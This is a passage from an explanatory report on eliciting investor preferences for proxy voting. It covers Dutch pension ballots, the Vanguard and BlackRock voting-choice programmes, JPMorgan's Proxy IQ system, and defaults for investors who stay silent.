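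In 2018, half the voters were asked whether to "add" the fourth goal and half whether to "leave out" a goal already in the plan. The wording made little difference overall, but it mattered more among members who had no idea what would happen to returns. Of these members, 59.4% chose four goals when asked about adding one, and 65.8% did when asked about leaving one out. Wording seems to have the most influence on people who know least, which is a concern if an agent writes its own ballots.

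Seeing how others had answered also changed the 2025 vote. A random 60% of voters received a message showing the 49 members' answers, which raised their support for expansion by about eight percentage points. Mentioning the three days of expert briefings in the message made almost no difference. If the published result covers everyone who voted, the messages added about five points to overall support for expansion. Without them, expansion and no change might have finished almost level.

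Neither vote included an estimate of the cost. In 2018 the researchers left it out because they feared it would influence people's choices. In 2025 the fund warned that returns might be lower and risk higher, and said the decision concerned about €15 of each member's monthly contribution, but it didn't say how much of that money a member might lose. An agent could easily give an example. If impact investments earned one percentage point a year less than the rest of the fund, raising them from 1% to 5% of the fund would cost a member with €100,000 about €40 a year. Some members would find that trivial and others wouldn't, and a vote without such a figure doesn't show who holds which view.

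Discussion mostly helped people to form a view. The share of the group with no opinion on whether to expand sustainable investing fell from two thirds before the three days to 16% by the end. The share willing to give up some return fell only slightly, from 55.8% to 53.5%. But many who had started with a fixed principle, regardless of its results, came to care about what an investment would achieve. An agent that asks an unprepared member for instructions may therefore record a rule, such as "never own oil companies", that the member would drop after learning more.

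### Choosing a voting policy from a menu

Large American fund companies now let some investors choose a written voting policy, and the fund votes each one's proportion of its shares accordingly. This is close to the separate-giving rule for the ten-member pool, since no investor's choice overrides another's. But each company whose shares the fund holds still makes a single decision by counting all the votes, so a minority of shareholders can be outvoted.

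By July 2026, 507,000 Vanguard investors had picked a policy, up from 82,000 a year earlier (Vanguard, 2026). The table shows what they chose, weighted by the money they hold.

| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the company's board | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| The fund's own policy | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Egan-Jones, shareholder value only | – | – | 23% | 22% |
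| Glass Lewis, environmental and social | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Copy other shareholders | – | – | 1% | 1% |
| Don't vote | 2% | 2% | – | – |

Different people answered each year, so the table doesn't necessarily mean that investors lost interest in the environment. The average participant's holding rose from about $110,000 in 2025 to $300,000 in 2026, so wealthier investors or institutions must have joined. Vanguard also added the Egan-Jones policy, which immediately drew almost a quarter of the money, so perhaps some earlier participants had settled for a policy they only partly liked.

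Weighting by money also obscures the choices of many small savers. Among investors with accounts at Vanguard itself, 38% of those under 30 and 16% of those aged 62 to 80 chose the environmental and social policy. Both figures are above the overall 12%, probably because people who choose that policy tend to have less money in the funds.

Some investors are counted as having a choice even when someone else makes it for them. For example, nearly 80 employers and other retirement plan sponsors took part on behalf of more than a million savers.

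BlackRock runs a similar programme, mainly for institutions. Clients can write their own policy, choose one from an outside firm, direct certain votes themselves or leave everything to BlackRock. The outside policies include Catholic, climate and trade-union ones. In June 2026, clients were using the programme for $923 billion of the $3.96 trillion that was eligible. More than half of the money BlackRock's index funds held in shares was not eligible.

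### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

JPMorgan's asset-management business uses an AI system called Proxy IQ for part of its shareholder voting. According to Private Banker International's *JPMorgan ends proxy advisers*, the system manages votes and analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, then makes recommendations to portfolio managers. Banking Dive quotes an internal memo from early 2026 in which JPMorgan says that no other large investment firm had yet entirely stopped using outside proxy advisers for its American votes.

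So the system acts for JPMorgan and its managers under the company's own voting principles, not as a delegate for each saver. JPMorgan doesn't appear to have said publicly whether a client can override a particular recommendation. Under the SEC's guidance, a large client with its own account could agree on different voting terms in advance. A saver in a mutual fund has less say, because the adviser's legal client is the fund, and the fund's board sets those terms.

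An in-house system removes one outside influence, and a portfolio manager who knows the company can reject a bad recommendation. But JPMorgan is also a bank that does business with many of the companies whose shares it votes, so it still has a conflict of interest. Hall's replica of a proxy adviser changed its votes after small changes to its instructions, which suggests that clients should see the wording of those instructions as well as the votes. Atkins has urged advisers to rely less on any single source of voting advice, and one in-house model could easily become such a source.

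### What silence means

Vanguard's *Investor Choice* puts the number of eligible investors at nearly 22 million, which means only about 2% have picked a policy. Yet in a 2026 survey for Vanguard, 85% of investors said it was important for fund managers to consider their preferences (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). Agreeing with that in a survey takes less effort than choosing a policy, which requires finding a form and reading descriptions of five policies.

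If investors don't choose a voting policy, Vanguard votes their shares under the fund's own policy. Because so few investors choose, this default matters far more than the options they are offered. Participants held about $151 billion of the $4 trillion in eligible funds. The table shows how much of that $4 trillion would be voted under the fund's own policy with each of three defaults.

| What happens to silent investors' shares | Share of the $4 trillion voted under the fund's own policy |
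|---|---|
| The fund's own policy applies | 97% |
| The fund divides them as active choosers did | 28% |
| Nobody votes them | 1% |

Investors who actively chose a policy assigned only 28% of their money to the fund's own, so not choosing is weak evidence that the other investors support it. However, 28% probably underestimates support among the majority who did not choose, because investors who like the default have the least reason to fill in a form.

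BlackRock describes leaving the votes to the firm as "itself a choice". That may be reasonable for a pension fund with lawyers and a voting committee, but it is harder to justify for individual savers, who may not know that a choice exists. Before the Dutch discussions, some members in focus groups didn't realise that the fund invested their contributions.

Under SEC guidance in the United States, a client's informed consent can be implicit, depending on the circumstances, and an adviser with broad powers may have authority to vote even if the contract never mentions voting. This consent again comes from the fund, so its board can agree to a voting policy that most of its investors have never heard of. The board's agreement may make the vote lawful, but an agent shouldn't record it as the members' opinion.

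A more neutral default is to copy how other shareholders vote. If they split 60:40, the fund splits its silent investors' shares 60:40 too, which doesn't change the result when a majority of votes cast decides it. The SEC now openly accepts this arrangement, and also lets advisers agree with clients to abstain or not to vote at all. Not voting seems unlikely to disrupt most meetings, since a study cited by the SEC estimated that about 3% of company meetings would fall short of a quorum if index funds stayed away. But copying others gives more weight to whoever does vote, and a silent investor might trust the fund's staff more than a company's founder with a large stake.

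Asking again is difficult. When the Dutch fund invited 20,000 members to its paid discussions, only 154 expressed interest, an even lower rate than for the ballots. An agent would learn more by choosing a few hundred silent members at random and contacting each one repeatedly by phone or letter. If 400 answered, their views would usually be within about five percentage points of the whole silent group's. The agent should record those who still didn't reply as "no answer", separately from members who chose the default.
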